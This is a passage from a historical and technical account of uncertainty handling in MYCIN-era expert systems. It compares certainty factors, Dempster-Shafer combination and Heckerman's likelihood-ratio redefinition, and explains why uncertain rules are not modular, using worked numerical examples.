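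The criticism seems better founded for INTERNIST-1 than for MYCIN. Shortliffe and Buchanan defined certainty factors as changes in belief, whereas INTERNIST-1's creators described evoking strengths as something like posterior probabilities from the start. Horvitz and Heckerman base their argument on how the numbers were defined and combined, and do not measure how many diagnoses went wrong as a result. Evoking strengths were only part of the score, and the other parts may have offset some of the error.

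### Dempster-Shafer theory applied to MYCIN

None of these methods distinguishes a lack of evidence from strong evidence on both sides. Quinlan raised this objection to PROSPECTOR's single probabilities. He thought MYCIN avoided the problem by keeping separate measures of belief and disbelief, but that merging them into one certainty factor, as EMYCIN did, lost this distinction.

Arthur Dempster developed a theory in the 1960s that keeps the distinction, and Glenn Shafer extended it in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976). In *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, a chapter of the 1984 book on MYCIN, Jean Gordon and Edward Shortliffe worked out how to apply the theory to the program.

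Dempster-Shafer theory starts with a complete list of mutually exclusive hypotheses, such as the possible identities of an organism. Evidence distributes a total belief of 1 over sets of these hypotheses. If a rule supports *Pseudomonas* with strength 0.4, then 0.4 goes to *Pseudomonas* and the remaining 0.6 goes to the whole list, so it stays uncommitted instead of counting as belief in "not *Pseudomonas*". This is what the *Streptococcus* expert had wanted when rejecting the implied 0.3 for "not *Streptococcus*".

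Dempster's method combines two rules by multiplying each portion of belief from the first by each portion from the second, and assigning each product to the hypotheses the two portions have in common. In Gordon and Shortliffe's example, a second rule supports *Pseudomonas* with strength 0.7.

| | Second rule: *Pseudomonas*, 0.7 | Second rule: uncommitted, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First rule: *Pseudomonas*, 0.4 | *Pseudomonas*, 0.28 | *Pseudomonas*, 0.12 |
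| First rule: uncommitted, 0.6 | *Pseudomonas*, 0.42 | uncommitted, 0.18 |

The three products for *Pseudomonas* add up to 0.82. MYCIN calculates the same result as 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6. The two methods always agree when both rules support the same hypothesis, because each leaves (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.7) of the belief uncommitted. Gordon and Shortliffe trace this rule to Jakob Bernoulli's *Ars Conjectandi* (1713).

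The methods give different results when rules conflict. Suppose one rule supports *Pseudomonas* with strength 0.4 and another opposes it with strength 0.8. Dempster's method assigns 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to the impossible combination "*Pseudomonas* and not *Pseudomonas*", discards this portion, and divides the others by the remaining 0.68. This gives a belief of 0.118 in *Pseudomonas* and 0.706 in its negation, with 0.176 uncommitted. MYCIN's 1977 function gives a single factor of −0.667, in which the favourable rule only weakens the unfavourable one.

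If the two rules have the same strength s, MYCIN returns 0, as if neither had applied. Dempster's method assigns a belief of s/(1 + s) to each side, which is 1/3 when s = 0.5. Gordon and Shortliffe preferred Dempster's result, since equal evidence for and against a hypothesis should not look like an absence of evidence. The distinction can matter to a physician deciding whether another test is worthwhile.

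When the certainty factors serve as degrees of support, the theory can also be applied to the hospital findings.

| Method | Two favourable findings | One favourable, one unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN, 1977 function | certainty factor 0.75 | certainty factor −0.6 |
| PROSPECTOR | probability 0.9 | probability 0.2 |
| Weight of evidence, without the prior | 3.58 | 0 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 0.75 for, 0.25 uncommitted | 1/6 for, 2/3 against, 1/6 uncommitted |

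Dempster's method shows the conflict in the last column, but its result is still strongly against *Streptococcus*, even though the two findings cancel. This is because it uses the unequal strengths of 0.5 and 0.8 from the original definition. Gordon and Shortliffe proposed keeping the experts' factors unchanged, which made the method easy to try but also kept any errors in them.

Grosof's translation instead divided all the belief from a finding between the hypothesis and its negation in the proportion L to 1, so that a ratio of 6 puts 6/7 on *Streptococcus* and 1/7 on "not *Streptococcus*". In this special case, Dempster's method gives the same results as multiplying likelihood ratios and requires the same assumption of conditional independence. Schocken and Kleindorfer, in *Artificial Intelligence Dialects of the Bayesian Belief Revision Language*, also found that versions of certainty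 factors and of Dempster-Shafer theory were equivalent to each other and to a special case of Bayesian inference. Grosof's translation gives the right results for the hospital findings, but it leaves no belief uncommitted, so it lacks the feature that had attracted the Stanford group.

Under either translation, the method requires the sources of evidence to be independent. Shafer had "no conclusive a priori argument" for Dempster's rule. Quinlan observed that MYCIN, PROSPECTOR and the programs based on Dempster-Shafer theory all relied on some form of independence, which fails whenever two pieces of evidence share a source. His own system, INFERNO, made no assumption about how pieces of evidence were related, so its conclusions were guaranteed to follow from its inputs. But those conclusions were less definite, because two findings whose overlap is unknown, such as the favourable pair in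 the hospital, may not support any conclusion.

Dempster-Shafer theory improved on MYCIN in how it handles competing hypotheses. In Shortliffe and Buchanan's example, an expert gave 0.7 to one organism and 0.4 to another on the same evidence, which broke their requirement that such values total no more than 1. If two separate rules supply these numbers, MYCIN leaves both unchanged. Dempster's method discards the 0.28 that would support both organisms at once and reduces the beliefs to 0.58 and 0.17, with 0.25 uncommitted, so support for one organism automatically counts against the other.

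Under Dempster-Shafer theory, a rule could also assign belief to a group of organisms and leave open which member was responsible. Gordon and Shortliffe admitted that some MYCIN rules listed several gram-negative organisms with different certainty factors, "based more on guesswork than on solid data", when the evidence supported the family Enterobacteriaceae as a whole. Physicians often choose treatment at the family level anyway.

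The group never implemented the theory in MYCIN. A scheme by Jeffrey Barnett kept the computing time proportional to the number of organisms if each rule concerned a single organism. If the rules also covered families and other groups of organisms, the time would grow exponentially. Gordon and Shortliffe left a practical method for that case to later work.

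## Certainty factors redefined through the likelihood ratio, 1984 to 1986

MYCIN's combining functions give the same result whichever rule applies first. In *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, Heckerman (1985) showed that the original definition of certainty factors conflicts with these functions, and he therefore argued for a new one. He kept Shortliffe and Buchanan's criteria for combining evidence but dropped their formula. The quantities that meet these criteria are all versions of the likelihood ratio.

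### The order of the evidence

In Heckerman's example, a hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.4, one rule supports it with strength 0.7, and another opposes it with strength 0.5. Under the original definition, the supporting rule removes 0.7 of the disbelief, which raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.82. The opposing rule then removes half the belief, which lowers the probability to 0.41. If the opposing rule comes first, it lowers the probability from 0.4 to 0.2, and the supporting rule then removes 0.7 of the remaining disbelief of 0.8, which raises the probability to 0.76. The same evidence therefore gives different probabilities depending on the order in which the rules are applied.

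MYCIN's 1977 function gives a certainty factor of 0.4 in either order. By the original definition, this would correspond to a probability of 0.64, which neither order produces.

Heckerman traced the trouble to an asymmetry in the formula, which measures favourable evidence relative to the distance from the prior up to 1, and unfavourable evidence relative to the distance down to 0. Two favourable rules can be applied in either order, because each multiplies the disbelief by a fixed fraction. The same is true of two unfavourable rules, which each multiply the belief. But when the rules disagree, one multiplies the disbelief and the other the belief, so the result depends on which is applied first.

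Correctly calculated probabilities never depend on the order of the evidence. The example goes wrong because it gives the second rule the same strength it would have had alone. Heckerman thought the MYCIN team had assumed this implicitly, because they wrote each certainty factor as a function of one hypothesis and one finding so that the rules would stay modular. (Later writers disputed whether the definition itself requires it.)

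Horvitz and Heckerman showed that, under the original definition, the certainty factor of a favourable finding also depends on the order of the findings when they are conditionally independent given h and given not-h. In their example, a hypothesis has a prior of 0.01 and a finding has a likelihood ratio of 99. The finding raises the odds from 1/99 to 1 and the probability to 0.5, so its certainty factor is 0.49. A second finding with the same ratio then raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.99, which gives a certainty factor of 0.98. The second finding gets about twice the factor because it came later, although both are equally strong evidence. MYCIN would store 0.49 for each and combine them to about 0.74, while the full rise from 0.01 to 0.99 corresponds to a factor of 0.99.

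The likelihood ratio stays at 99 for both findings because they are conditionally independent. The ratio also avoids the objection that using the posterior as a fixed rule strength would mean evidence could never change belief.

### The criteria as axioms

Shortliffe and Buchanan had justified their combining functions by the criteria they met, not by deriving them from the 1975 formula. Heckerman made these criteria the definition, so that a certainty factor is any quantity that satisfies them. His axioms for merging rules come to this:

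- Certainty factors are numbers from −1 to 1, and a larger number means a larger change in favour of the hypothesis.
- The factor for a finding is the same whatever other evidence is already known.
- Neither the order of the findings nor their grouping affects the result.
- If one finding has a higher factor than another, it still does after each is combined with the same third finding.
- A factor of 0 leaves any other factor unchanged.
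- Two factors of equal size and opposite sign cancel to 0.
- A factor of 1 or −1 overrides any other factor, and the combination of 1 and −1 is undefined.

The second axiom is modularity, which Shortliffe and Buchanan had left unstated. They had not listed the cancelling of opposites as a criterion either, but their function had this property, and Heckerman made it an axiom. Its substantial claim is that for any inconclusive finding, some possible finding would exactly undo its effect. The rest is labelling, because one can then always number the scale so that the two findings have opposite signs.

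To count as a probabilistic interpretation, a quantity also had to depend smoothly on only the prior and posterior probabilities, and to increase with the posterior when the prior was fixed. It had to equal 1 when the evidence proved the hypothesis and −1 when the evidence refuted it. The original definition orders the evidence correctly and has the right extreme values, but it fails the axioms for combination.

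### From a group to the log odds

Petr Hájek, a mathematician in Prague, had already studied the algebra of such numbers without reference to probability, in a 1984 technical report and in *Combining functions for certainty degrees in consulting systems* (1985). Certainty factors other than 1 and −1 form an ordered commutative group, which is a set with an operation that can be applied in any order or grouping, an element that changes nothing, an inverse for every element, and an ordering that the operation preserves. The most familiar example is the real numbers under addition.

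On an unbroken interval such as the one from −1 to 1, they are in effect the only example, because any such operation becomes ordinary addition after a suitable change of scale. For two positive factors in MYCIN, the change of scale is −ln(1 − X), where ln is the natural logarithm. A factor of 0.5 becomes 0.693 and a factor of 0.9 becomes 2.303. Their sum, 2.996, converts back to 0.95, which MYCIN calculates as 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5.

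The result depends on enough copies of any positive factor outweighing any other factor less than 1, which the interval guarantees. Valdes, in *Partially Ordered Combining Structures and Multiple Sources of Knowledge Evidences*, describes a system that lacks this property. It ranks several experts by credit, and a lower-ranked expert decides only where those above cannot. No amount of support from the second expert then outweighs the slightest preference of the first, so single numbers combined by addition cannot represent their combined opinion.

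Heckerman's next step brings in probability. Suppose that one finding moves the probability of h from x to y and a second moves it from y to z. On the additive scale, the change from x to z must equal the change from x to y plus the change from y to z. Changes in altitude behave in this way, because each is the difference between the heights of two points. The additive factor must likewise be a difference:

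additive factor = F(posterior) − F(prior)

for some increasing function F.

If findings are conditionally independent given h and given not-h, each finding multiplies the odds on h by the same likelihood ratio, whatever the starting odds. By modularity, it must also add the same amount to F each time. If F is smooth, it must therefore be the logarithm of the odds, apart from constants. So the additive factor is the change in log odds, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and the certainty factor is an increasing function of the likelihood ratio.

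Conditional independence is an assumption in this argument. In an appendix, Heckerman considers other choices of F and finds that each would require all the evidence to be dependent in the same way, determined by F. He thought this much less attractive and added conditional independence to his requirements. For favourable evidence, the original definition corresponds to one such alternative, F = −ln(1 − P), which requires findings to be independent in the whole population and given not-h, as Adams had found. This F does not work for unfavourable evidence, because it is 0 at a probability of 0, where refutation would require it to be infinitely negative. The original definition uses ln P for unfavourable evidence, and this change of scale makes the result depend on the order of the evidence.

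The implication also runs the other way. If F is the log odds and certainty factors are modular, the findings must be conditionally independent. A constant likelihood ratio for the presence of a finding is not quite enough. Suppose a finding has probabilities of 0.3 given h and 0.05 given not-h, and that other evidence doubles both. The ratio is still 6, although the findings are plainly dependent. But the ratio for the absence of the finding falls from 0.7/0.95, or 0.74, to 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. Only one pair of probabilities is consistent with both ratios, so if both stay constant, the probabilities have to stay constant too. (The exception is a finding that has no bearing on h.)

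Heckerman soon found that the conclusion hardly depended on MYCIN. In 1946 the physicist R. T. Cox had shown that any measure of belief with a few natural properties must be a transformed probability. *An Axiomatic Framework for Belief Updates* (Heckerman, 2013), written in 1986, did the same for changes in belief. Heckerman assumed that the prior and the belief update together determine the posterior, that logically equivalent statements receive the same update, and that successive updates combine into one. These assumptions do not limit updates to a range or require opposite updates to cancel.

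With three pieces of evidence, one can combine the first two and then add the third, or combine the last two and add them to the first. Both routes use the same evidence, so a combining function g must satisfy

g(g(x, y), z) = g(x, g(y, z))

The mathematician János Aczél had shown that a continuous, increasing function with this property is addition on some scale. The argument then continues as before and leads to the likelihood ratio once conditional independence accompanies modularity.

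The more general version also distinguishes multiplying likelihood ratios from assuming independence. Bayes' theorem always allows likelihood ratios to be multiplied, even for dependent findings, provided that the ratio for the second finding is calculated given the first. Independence is needed only when a program reuses a ratio that an expert gave for the finding by itself, as a modular rule does. Heckerman hoped the axioms would let anyone dissatisfied with the approach identify the property they rejected. He did not present the axioms as proof that a measure of evidence must take this form.

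### The reading that gives the 1977 function

The likelihood ratio runs from 0 to infinity, and a certainty factor has to run from −1 to 1. Infinitely many increasing functions make the conversion and satisfy the axioms. Heckerman worked mainly with (L − 1)/(L + 1), where L is the likelihood ratio. This is the measure Duda had noticed in 1975. In terms of probabilities it is

(P(h|e) − P(h)) / (P(h|e) + P(h) − 2 × P(h|e) × P(h))

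The numerator is the same as in the original definition, but the denominator treats the prior and the posterior alike. The new combining function is similar to MYCIN's. Heckerman describes the two functions as never more than a few percent apart when one factor is 0.5, but if the other factor is −0.75, MYCIN's function gives −0.5 and the new one gives −0.4.

Another reading reproduces the 1977 function exactly. Heckerman mentioned it only briefly in 1985 and set it out in full in *The Certainty Factor Model*:

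CF = (L − 1)/L if L is at least 1

CF = L − 1 if L is less than 1

The first line equals 1 − 1/L. To check the formula, let two findings have ratios L₁ and L₂ and factors X and Y. Their combined ratio is L₁ × L₂.

If both factors are positive, 1/L₁ is 1 − X and 1/L₂ is 1 − Y. The combined factor is 1 − (1 − X)(1 − Y), or X + Y × (1 − X).

If both certainty factors are negative, L₁ is 1 + X and L₂ is 1 + Y. The combined factor is (1 + X)(1 + Y) − 1, which equals X + Y × (1 + X).

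If X is positive and Y negative, the combined ratio is (1 + Y)/(1 − X). When X has the larger absolute value, this ratio is above 1 and the factor is 1 − (1 − X)/(1 + Y), which equals (X + Y)/(1 + Y). When Y has the larger absolute value, the ratio is below 1 and the factor is (1 + Y)/(1 − X) − 1, which equals (X + Y)/(1 − X). In both cases, the denominator is 1 minus the smaller absolute value, as in van Melle's formula.

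The 1975 function agrees with this reading when all the evidence points the same way, but it treats mixed evidence differently. Suppose the favourable findings have a combined ratio of 1,000 and an opposing finding has a ratio of 1/5. Together they have a ratio of 200, which corresponds to a certainty factor of 0.995. The measure of belief is 0.999 and the measure of disbelief is 0.8, so the 1975 function gives 0.199. For a single finding with a ratio of 200, the same function gives 0.995. The 1975 result therefore depends on how the evidence divides into favourable and unfavourable parts, and no function of the overall likelihood ratio can reproduce it.

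Van Melle's denominator removes this dependence. He introduced it for practical reasons, but it also happens to make the function agree with Bayes' theorem when the findings are conditionally independent.

The new definition corrects the results in the invented hospital, where a favourable finding had a likelihood ratio of 6 and an unfavourable one a ratio of 1/6. Their certainty factors change from 0.5 and −0.8 to 0.83 and −0.83, which cancel, as they should. Two favourable findings combine to 0.972, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 36 and raises the probability of *Streptococcus* from 0.2 to 0.9. The 1977 function was already correct for these findings, and the errors came from applying it to factors calculated with the original definition.

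For favourable evidence, the old and new definitions can be compared directly:

original definition: CF = 1 − P(e|not-h) / P(e)

new reading: CF = 1 − P(e|not-h) / P(e|h)

Replacing P(e) with P(e|h) removes the prior from the factor, though the mix of alternatives to h still affects it.

### What the numbers on the scale mean

Infinitely many interpretations satisfy the axioms, so an expert's certainty factor of 0.5 does not by itself determine a likelihood ratio. The table compares the two interpretations above with another from Heckerman's paper. This third interpretation takes the cube root of ln L before compressing it into the interval from −1 to 1.

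| Reading | L for a factor of 0.5 | 0.5 combined with 0.5 | Ten factors of 0.1 combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duda's measure | 3 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 1977 function | 2 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Cube root | 3.8 | 0.60 | 0.21 |

The cube-root reading gives the kind of damping that *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* suggests for applications where many weak rules together reach near certainty too quickly. Heckerman wondered whether the Stanford team had such a scale in mind when they worried about this. With the 1977 function, a factor of 0.1 stands for a likelihood ratio of 1.11, and ten such ratios multiply to about 2.9. In the cube-root reading, the same factor stands for a ratio of only 1.008. Whether ten rules of strength 0.1 should count as substantial evidence therefore depends on what the experts meant by 0.1, which cannot be determined from the formula alone.

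Hájek, Hájková and colleagues, in *The Expert System Shell EQUANT-PC*, left this choice to the user. Their program attached whole numbers from −10 to 10 to its rules, and the user decided how to translate them into factors. They report a theorem that any combining function of this kind can be replaced by PROSPECTOR's without changing the ranking of conclusions, provided the numbers are translated suitably. The translation therefore matters more than the choice of formula.

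They tried five translations in a run that ranked ten ways of carrying out a cluster analysis, a statistical method for sorting cases into groups. With evenly spaced factors, one method came first and three others tied for last. With one of four randomly generated translations, those three ranked above the former winner. All five translations kept the rules' strengths in the same order and differed only in the spacing. Hájek and colleagues also considered the independence assumptions in the probabilistic derivations unrealistic and thought the derivations had only heuristic value.

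### A factor of 0.95 and a probability of 0.17

*The Certainty Factor Model* gives the example of Mr. Holmes's burglar alarm. Watson, who likes practical jokes, would report the alarm with probability 0.8 if it sounded and 0.4 if it did not, so his call has a likelihood ratio of 2 and a certainty factor of 0.5. Mrs. Gibbons, who is more reliable, would call with probability 0.4 if it sounded and 0.04 if it did not, so her call has a ratio of 10 and a factor of 0.9. Together, the two calls have a ratio of 20 and a factor of 0.95.

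If the alarm had a prior probability of 0.01, the calls would raise its odds from 1/99 to 20/99, a probability of about 0.17. Under the original definition, a factor of 0.95 means that the evidence removes 95% of the disbelief, which would raise the probability from 0.01 to 0.95. Under the new definition, a program can correctly display a factor of 0.95 for a hypothesis that is probably false.

The factor of 0.95 accurately measures the evidence, but someone who has to act on the conclusion also needs the prior. Grosof proposed treating the prior as one more piece of evidence. A prior of 0.01 then becomes a factor of about −0.99 on this scale. Combining −0.99 with 0.95 gives about −0.80, which is negative, so the alarm still probably did not sound. MYCIN left this step out, although most candidate organisms start far below even odds.

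### Chains of rules

Shortliffe and Buchanan had given no criteria for serial combination, so Heckerman supplied some. If a report proves the intermediate evidence e, h should receive the factor the rule gives for e, and if the report disproves e, h should receive the factor for the absence of e. An uninformative report should leave belief in h unchanged. Between these cases, the factor for h should change steadily with the factor for e.

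These conditions require a number that MYCIN did not store, the strength of the rule when its evidence is false. MYCIN in effect set it to 0 for every rule. To see what difference this makes, let a be P(e|h), let b be P(e|not-h), and let M be the likelihood ratio with which the report supports e. If the report bears on h only through e, its likelihood ratio for h is

L = (a × M + 1 − a) / (b × M + 1 − b)

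The numerator adds one term for each way the report could arise if h is true, with e present or absent, and the denominator does the same for not-h. Heckerman wrote the formula in terms of the rule's likelihood ratios for e and for not-e, which together determine a and b. Unlike PROSPECTOR's method, the formula doesn't need a separate prior for e, so experts cannot give one that contradicts their other estimates.

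In the next table, two rules each have a likelihood ratio of 6, which gives a strength of 0.83 on the scale that fits the 1977 function. One report supports e with a ratio of 7, a factor of 0.86, and another counts equally strongly against e.

| Rule | Factor for h, report supports e | Factor for h, report opposes e |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.30, b = 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.22 |
| a = 0.96, b = 0.16 | 0.71 | −0.79 |
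| MYCIN, for either rule | 0.71 | 0 |

MYCIN's product is nearly exact for the second rule when the report supports e, but too high for the first. In the first rule e is usually absent even when h is true, so an uncertain sign of e is weaker evidence about h, and a single number per rule cannot distinguish the two cases.

No choice of scale would give MYCIN's version an exact probabilistic interpretation. On any scale, a factor of 0 means a likelihood ratio of 1. If the absence of e has a ratio of 1, then 1 − a equals 1 − b, so a equals b and the presence of e is irrelevant too. A rule with any strength must therefore have some strength in the opposite direction when its evidence is false. This opposite strength can be slight if e is rare, but then only a strong report makes e probable enough to affect h, and multiplying the factors exaggerates the effect of a weaker report.

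On the scale of the 1977 function, the product is exact for favourable reports if a is 1, meaning that every case of h shows e. The absence of e would then refute h and should have a factor of −1, but MYCIN gives it 0. *The Certainty Factor Model* describes the multiplication as a close approximation on this scale, which is fair for favourable reports when most cases of h show e. In 1985, Heckerman had compared MYCIN's product with his own formula on Duda's scale and found that they disagreed considerably.

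The original definition makes multiplication exact for any favourable chain in which the report bears on h only through e, but it needs implausible assumptions to merge rules. The likelihood-ratio definition makes merging exact under ordinary conditional independence but no longer makes multiplication exact, so neither definition justifies all of MYCIN's arithmetic.

In Heckerman's example, liking parties is evidence of strength 0.8 that someone is an extrovert, and liking solo backpacking trips is evidence of strength 0.5 against it. Being an extrovert is evidence of strength 0.4 that someone does social work. For someone who likes both parties and solo trips, MYCIN combines 0.8 and −0.5 into 0.6 and multiplies by 0.4, which gives 0.24 for social work.

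Suppose that not being an extrovert counts against social work with strength 0.4. On Duda's scale, which Heckerman used here, the first two factors combine to 0.5 and the result for social work is 0.2. Multiplying the factors is exact on that scale when a rule is equally strong in both directions. On the scale that fits the 1977 function, the correct result is 0.19. Both results are close to MYCIN's 0.24.

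MYCIN and Heckerman's formula give different results for someone known only to like solo trips. MYCIN discards the rule because its premise has a negative certainty factor, so the belief in social work does not change. Heckerman's formula gives −0.2 on Duda's scale and would give −0.15 on the other. The evidence that the person is not an extrovert ought to make social work less likely, but MYCIN has no number for calculating how much less.

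These formulas apply only to tree-shaped inference networks, where no finding is connected to a hypothesis by two routes. MYCIN's network was not a tree, and its designers had added special procedures for such cases. Heckerman also rejected using the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or", because both conflict with conditional independence. He thought the model's assumptions rarely held in practice.

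### Questions for experts and users

Heckerman considered questions such as "How strongly does E confirm H?" too vague. If many scales satisfy the same axioms, two experts could understand the question, agree about the medicine, and still give different numbers. Experts can be asked a more precise question once the factor is defined as a specific function of the likelihood ratio.

One method is to ask for P(e|h) and P(e|not-h) and let the program calculate the factor. For the *Streptococcus* rule, the questions would be what percentage of streptococci appear as gram-positive cocci in chains, and what percentage of other organisms do. Answers of 95% and 7.5% give a likelihood ratio of 12.7 and a factor of 0.92. Without further questions, they also give the missing factor for the absence of the findings, which is −0.95.

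The other method is to give the expert a prior and ask for the posterior, which is simplest with a prior of one half. The expert imagines that half of the organisms are streptococci and says how probable *Streptococcus* would be after the three findings. The correct answer is 0.93, and because the prior odds are even, the posterior odds of 0.93 to 0.07 equal the likelihood ratio. On Duda's scale the factor is then twice the posterior minus 1, or 0.85. This method lets experts reason from findings to organism, as MYCIN's experts were used to doing, but they must set aside what they know about how common the organism is. Heckerman warned that people tend to stay too close to the prior they start from, and that they overestimate very small probabilities and underestimate very large ones.

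Errors of that kind are hard to see on a scale that ends at 1. If P(e|h) is 0.9 and an expert puts P(e|not-h) at 0.03 instead of 0.01, the likelihood ratio drops from 90 to 30, but the certainty factor drops only from 0.99 to 0.97. With a prior of 0.01, the posterior drops from 0.48 to 0.23. MYCIN's questions used a scale of 1 to 10. Under the new definition, the highest factor this scale allows short of proof, 0.9, corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 10, which is weaker evidence than the *Streptococcus* findings.

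Heckerman argued that a physician who enters an uncertain observation should also report a change in belief, because the program and the physician may start from different priors. He gave the example of a program for liver disease that asks whether a patient drinks frequently. Suppose, with invented figures, that the physician thought this 50% likely before asking and 25% likely after the patient denied it, while the program's prior was 20%. If the physician enters only the 25%, the program's probability that the patient drinks frequently rises from 20% to 25%, even though the patient denied it. If the physician enters both figures, the program can calculate a likelihood ratio of 1/3 and lower its probability from 20% to about 8%.

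The redefinition does not give a probabilistic meaning to MYCIN's existing factors. If an expert meant 0.7 as originally defined and assumed a prior of 0.2, the new factor should be 0.92. With a prior of 0.01, it should be 0.996. If the expert meant 0.7 as the posterior probability, the conversion is different but still requires the prior. The rules contain no record of these priors, so someone would have to question the experts again.

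## Why uncertain rules are not modular, 1986 to 1988

In February 1976, Yu's many weak meningitis rules led members of the MYCIN project to argue by email about whether a rule's strength could be independent of its context. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reprints the messages, in which Clancey doubted that Yu or anyone else could "assign facts a weighting that is independent of the entire context". Two rules that each support a fungal infection with strength 0.1 might together persuade a physician to take fungus seriously, while another two with the same strengths might not. MYCIN would compute the same total for both pairs because it combines only the numbers.

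Jan Aikins raised the more practical question of whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without hurting the performance of Yu's system. Yu answered that adding rules to MYCIN was already easy. The hard part was justifying a new rule, and things got harder still when the program began to recommend incorrect therapy after someone added it.

Clancey's memo of March 1976 proposed a test in which two rules of equal strength are each merged with the same third rule. If the expert gives the two merged rules different strengths, the original rules are not modular, because the combining function would have given both pairs the same strength. Clancey's own umbrella rules gave bad results even when only two were combined. MYCIN's function at the time gave −0.8 for a forecast of a 20% chance of rain combined with the fact that it was summer, but Clancey's own judgement of the two together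 was +0.21. He wrote that he had long assumed that "because a rule looks like a discrete object it is necessarily modular".

### Two meanings of modularity

*The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, written at Stanford in 1986 (Heckerman and Horvitz 2013), distinguishes two properties that had been confused. Rules are syntactically modular if one can add or delete a rule without rewriting the others. They are semantically modular if doing so also leaves the truth or strength of the others unchanged.

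Earlier descriptions of rule-based programs had not distinguished whether a program still runs after a rule is removed from whether the remaining rules still have the right strengths. One by Randall Davis, which Heckerman and Horvitz quote, points out that many such programs keep behaving reasonably while someone removes rule after rule, whereas removing a procedure from a conventional program usually cripples it. This observation shows only that the program still runs.

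Logical rules have both properties. "If two lines are parallel, they do not intersect" stays true whatever other rules a program contains, unless one of them contradicts it. Heckerman and Horvitz suspect that this is why people came to write knowledge as separate rules in the first place. MYCIN kept the format and attached numbers to it, and the belief that the rules were modular came along with the format. (Buchanan and Shortliffe had already conceded, at the end of their 1984 book, that many of MYCIN's rules lacked what Heckerman and Horvitz call semantic modularity.)

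To define the property formally, Heckerman and Horvitz give the certainty factor a third argument. Let k be any evidence already known when e comes in. Semantic modularity then means that

CF[h,e,k] = CF[h,e]

for every such k. The only exception is evidence that bears on h through e itself, which MYCIN handles with its rule for chains. A MYCIN rule has room for just one number, so the program assumes this equation whenever it combines two rules.

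The equation alone implies little about probabilities. Heckerman had proved that under MYCIN's criteria for combining evidence, the equation holds if and only if the findings are conditionally independent given h and given not-h, provided that the factor for the absence of a finding also stays constant.

### Two urns

Heckerman and Horvitz illustrate the equivalence with a standard example from probability theory. One urn contains one white ball and two black ones, and another contains two white balls and one black one. Someone draws balls from one of the urns without knowing which urn it is. Let h be the hypothesis that it is the first urn. The probability of drawing a black ball is 2/3 if h is true and 1/3 if h is false, so a black ball has a likelihood ratio of 2. This corresponds to a certainty factor of 0.5 on the scale that fits MYCIN's 1977 function.

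Suppose the person keeps each ball out of the urn. If the first ball is black, a second black ball proves h and has a certainty factor of 1, because the other urn had only one black ball. If the first ball is white, the first urn has two black balls left and the second urn has one of each colour. The probability of drawing a black ball next is then 1 from the first urn and 1/2 from the second, so its certainty factor is 0.5 again. The rule "if the ball is black, conclude that it is the first urn" therefore needs a strength of 1 after a black ball and 0.5 after a white one. MYCIN would give h a combined certainty factor of 0.75 after two black balls, although h is certain.

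The second case also shows why the absence of a finding matters. A black ball has the same likelihood ratio after a white ball as it does on the first draw, so this rule looks modular even though the draws are dependent. The dependence appears if the second ball is also white. The first white ball has a factor of −0.5, but the second should have a factor of −1, because the first urn had only one white ball and h must therefore be false.

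If the person puts each ball back before drawing again, the draws are conditionally independent given either urn. Each black ball then has a certainty factor of 0.5 and each white ball has a factor of −0.5, regardless of the number of draws. The factors for two black balls combine to 0.75, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 4, which correctly raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.8. The factors for seven black balls and three white ones combine to 0.94, which is also correct.

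### A third urn

This no longer works when there are three hypotheses. In the next example, the first urn contains one white ball and one black ball, the second contains two white balls, and the third contains two black balls. The three urns are equally likely, and the person puts the ball back after each draw.

The draws are still independent given any particular urn, but "not the first urn" now covers two urns with different contents. Before any draw, the probability of a black ball is 1/2 if the urn is the first one and also 1/2 if it is not, the average of 0 and 1. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a black ball has a certainty factor of 0 for the first urn.

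A white ball changes this by ruling out the third urn. If the urn is not the first, it must then be the second, which has no black balls, so a black ball now proves that the urn is the first. The black ball's factor has gone from 0 to 1. A program with one number per rule would store 0 for black and 0 for white, so after seeing one of each it would still give the first urn a factor of 0, even though the two balls together prove that the urn is the first.

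The problem remains even when no single draw can eliminate an urn. In *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, a 1987 conference paper, Heckerman and Horvitz retell the example with jars of jelly beans and add one white and one black bean to each jar. Each white bean drawn still makes the mostly white jar account for more of the probability of "not the first jar". Black beans are rare in that jar, so the factor that a black bean should have for the first jar depends on the earlier draws, as the table shows.

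| White beans drawn so far | Factor of a black bean for the first jar |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.46 |

The factor keeps changing with every draw. Heckerman and Horvitz state that representing N draws correctly in this version takes more than N rules.

The naive Bayes model handles all of these urns and jars because it requires independence only given each hypothesis. MYCIN's function for merging rules also requires independence given each hypothesis's negation. The two assumptions coincide when there are only two hypotheses, since each is the negation of the other, but MYCIN's is stronger when there are three or more.

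*The Certainty Factor Model* gives the example of identifying an unknown aircraft from its airspeed, fuselage size and heat plume. It may be reasonable to treat these clues as independent within each type of aircraft. But among all aircraft except one particular fighter, the clues are dependent, because a high speed suggests some other fighter and therefore a small fuselage.

This result was awkward because certainty factors were supposed to avoid the unrealistic assumptions of naive Bayes. They do have an advantage when evidence arrives through an intermediate step, as the calls from Watson and Mrs. Gibbons do through the alarm. They are at a disadvantage when several findings bear directly on one of several competing hypotheses, as in MYCIN's central task of identifying an organism.

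### What the theorems proved

Researchers needed several attempts to establish how serious the consequences of the stronger assumption are. In 1981, Pednault, Zucker and Muresan argued that under this assumption no finding could change any probability. They directed their argument at PROSPECTOR, which made the same assumptions.

In *Independence Assumptions and Bayesian Updating*, Glymour (1985) showed that the conclusion was false. The original proof relied on a result A. Hussain had published in 1972, whose derivation contained an algebraic error. Glymour's counterexample has three equally likely hypotheses and two findings. One finding is present exactly when the first hypothesis is true. The other, like a coin toss, has a probability of 1/2 whichever hypothesis is true and is independent of everything else, so all the independence conditions hold. Yet the first finding raises the probability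 of the first hypothesis from 1/3 to 1.

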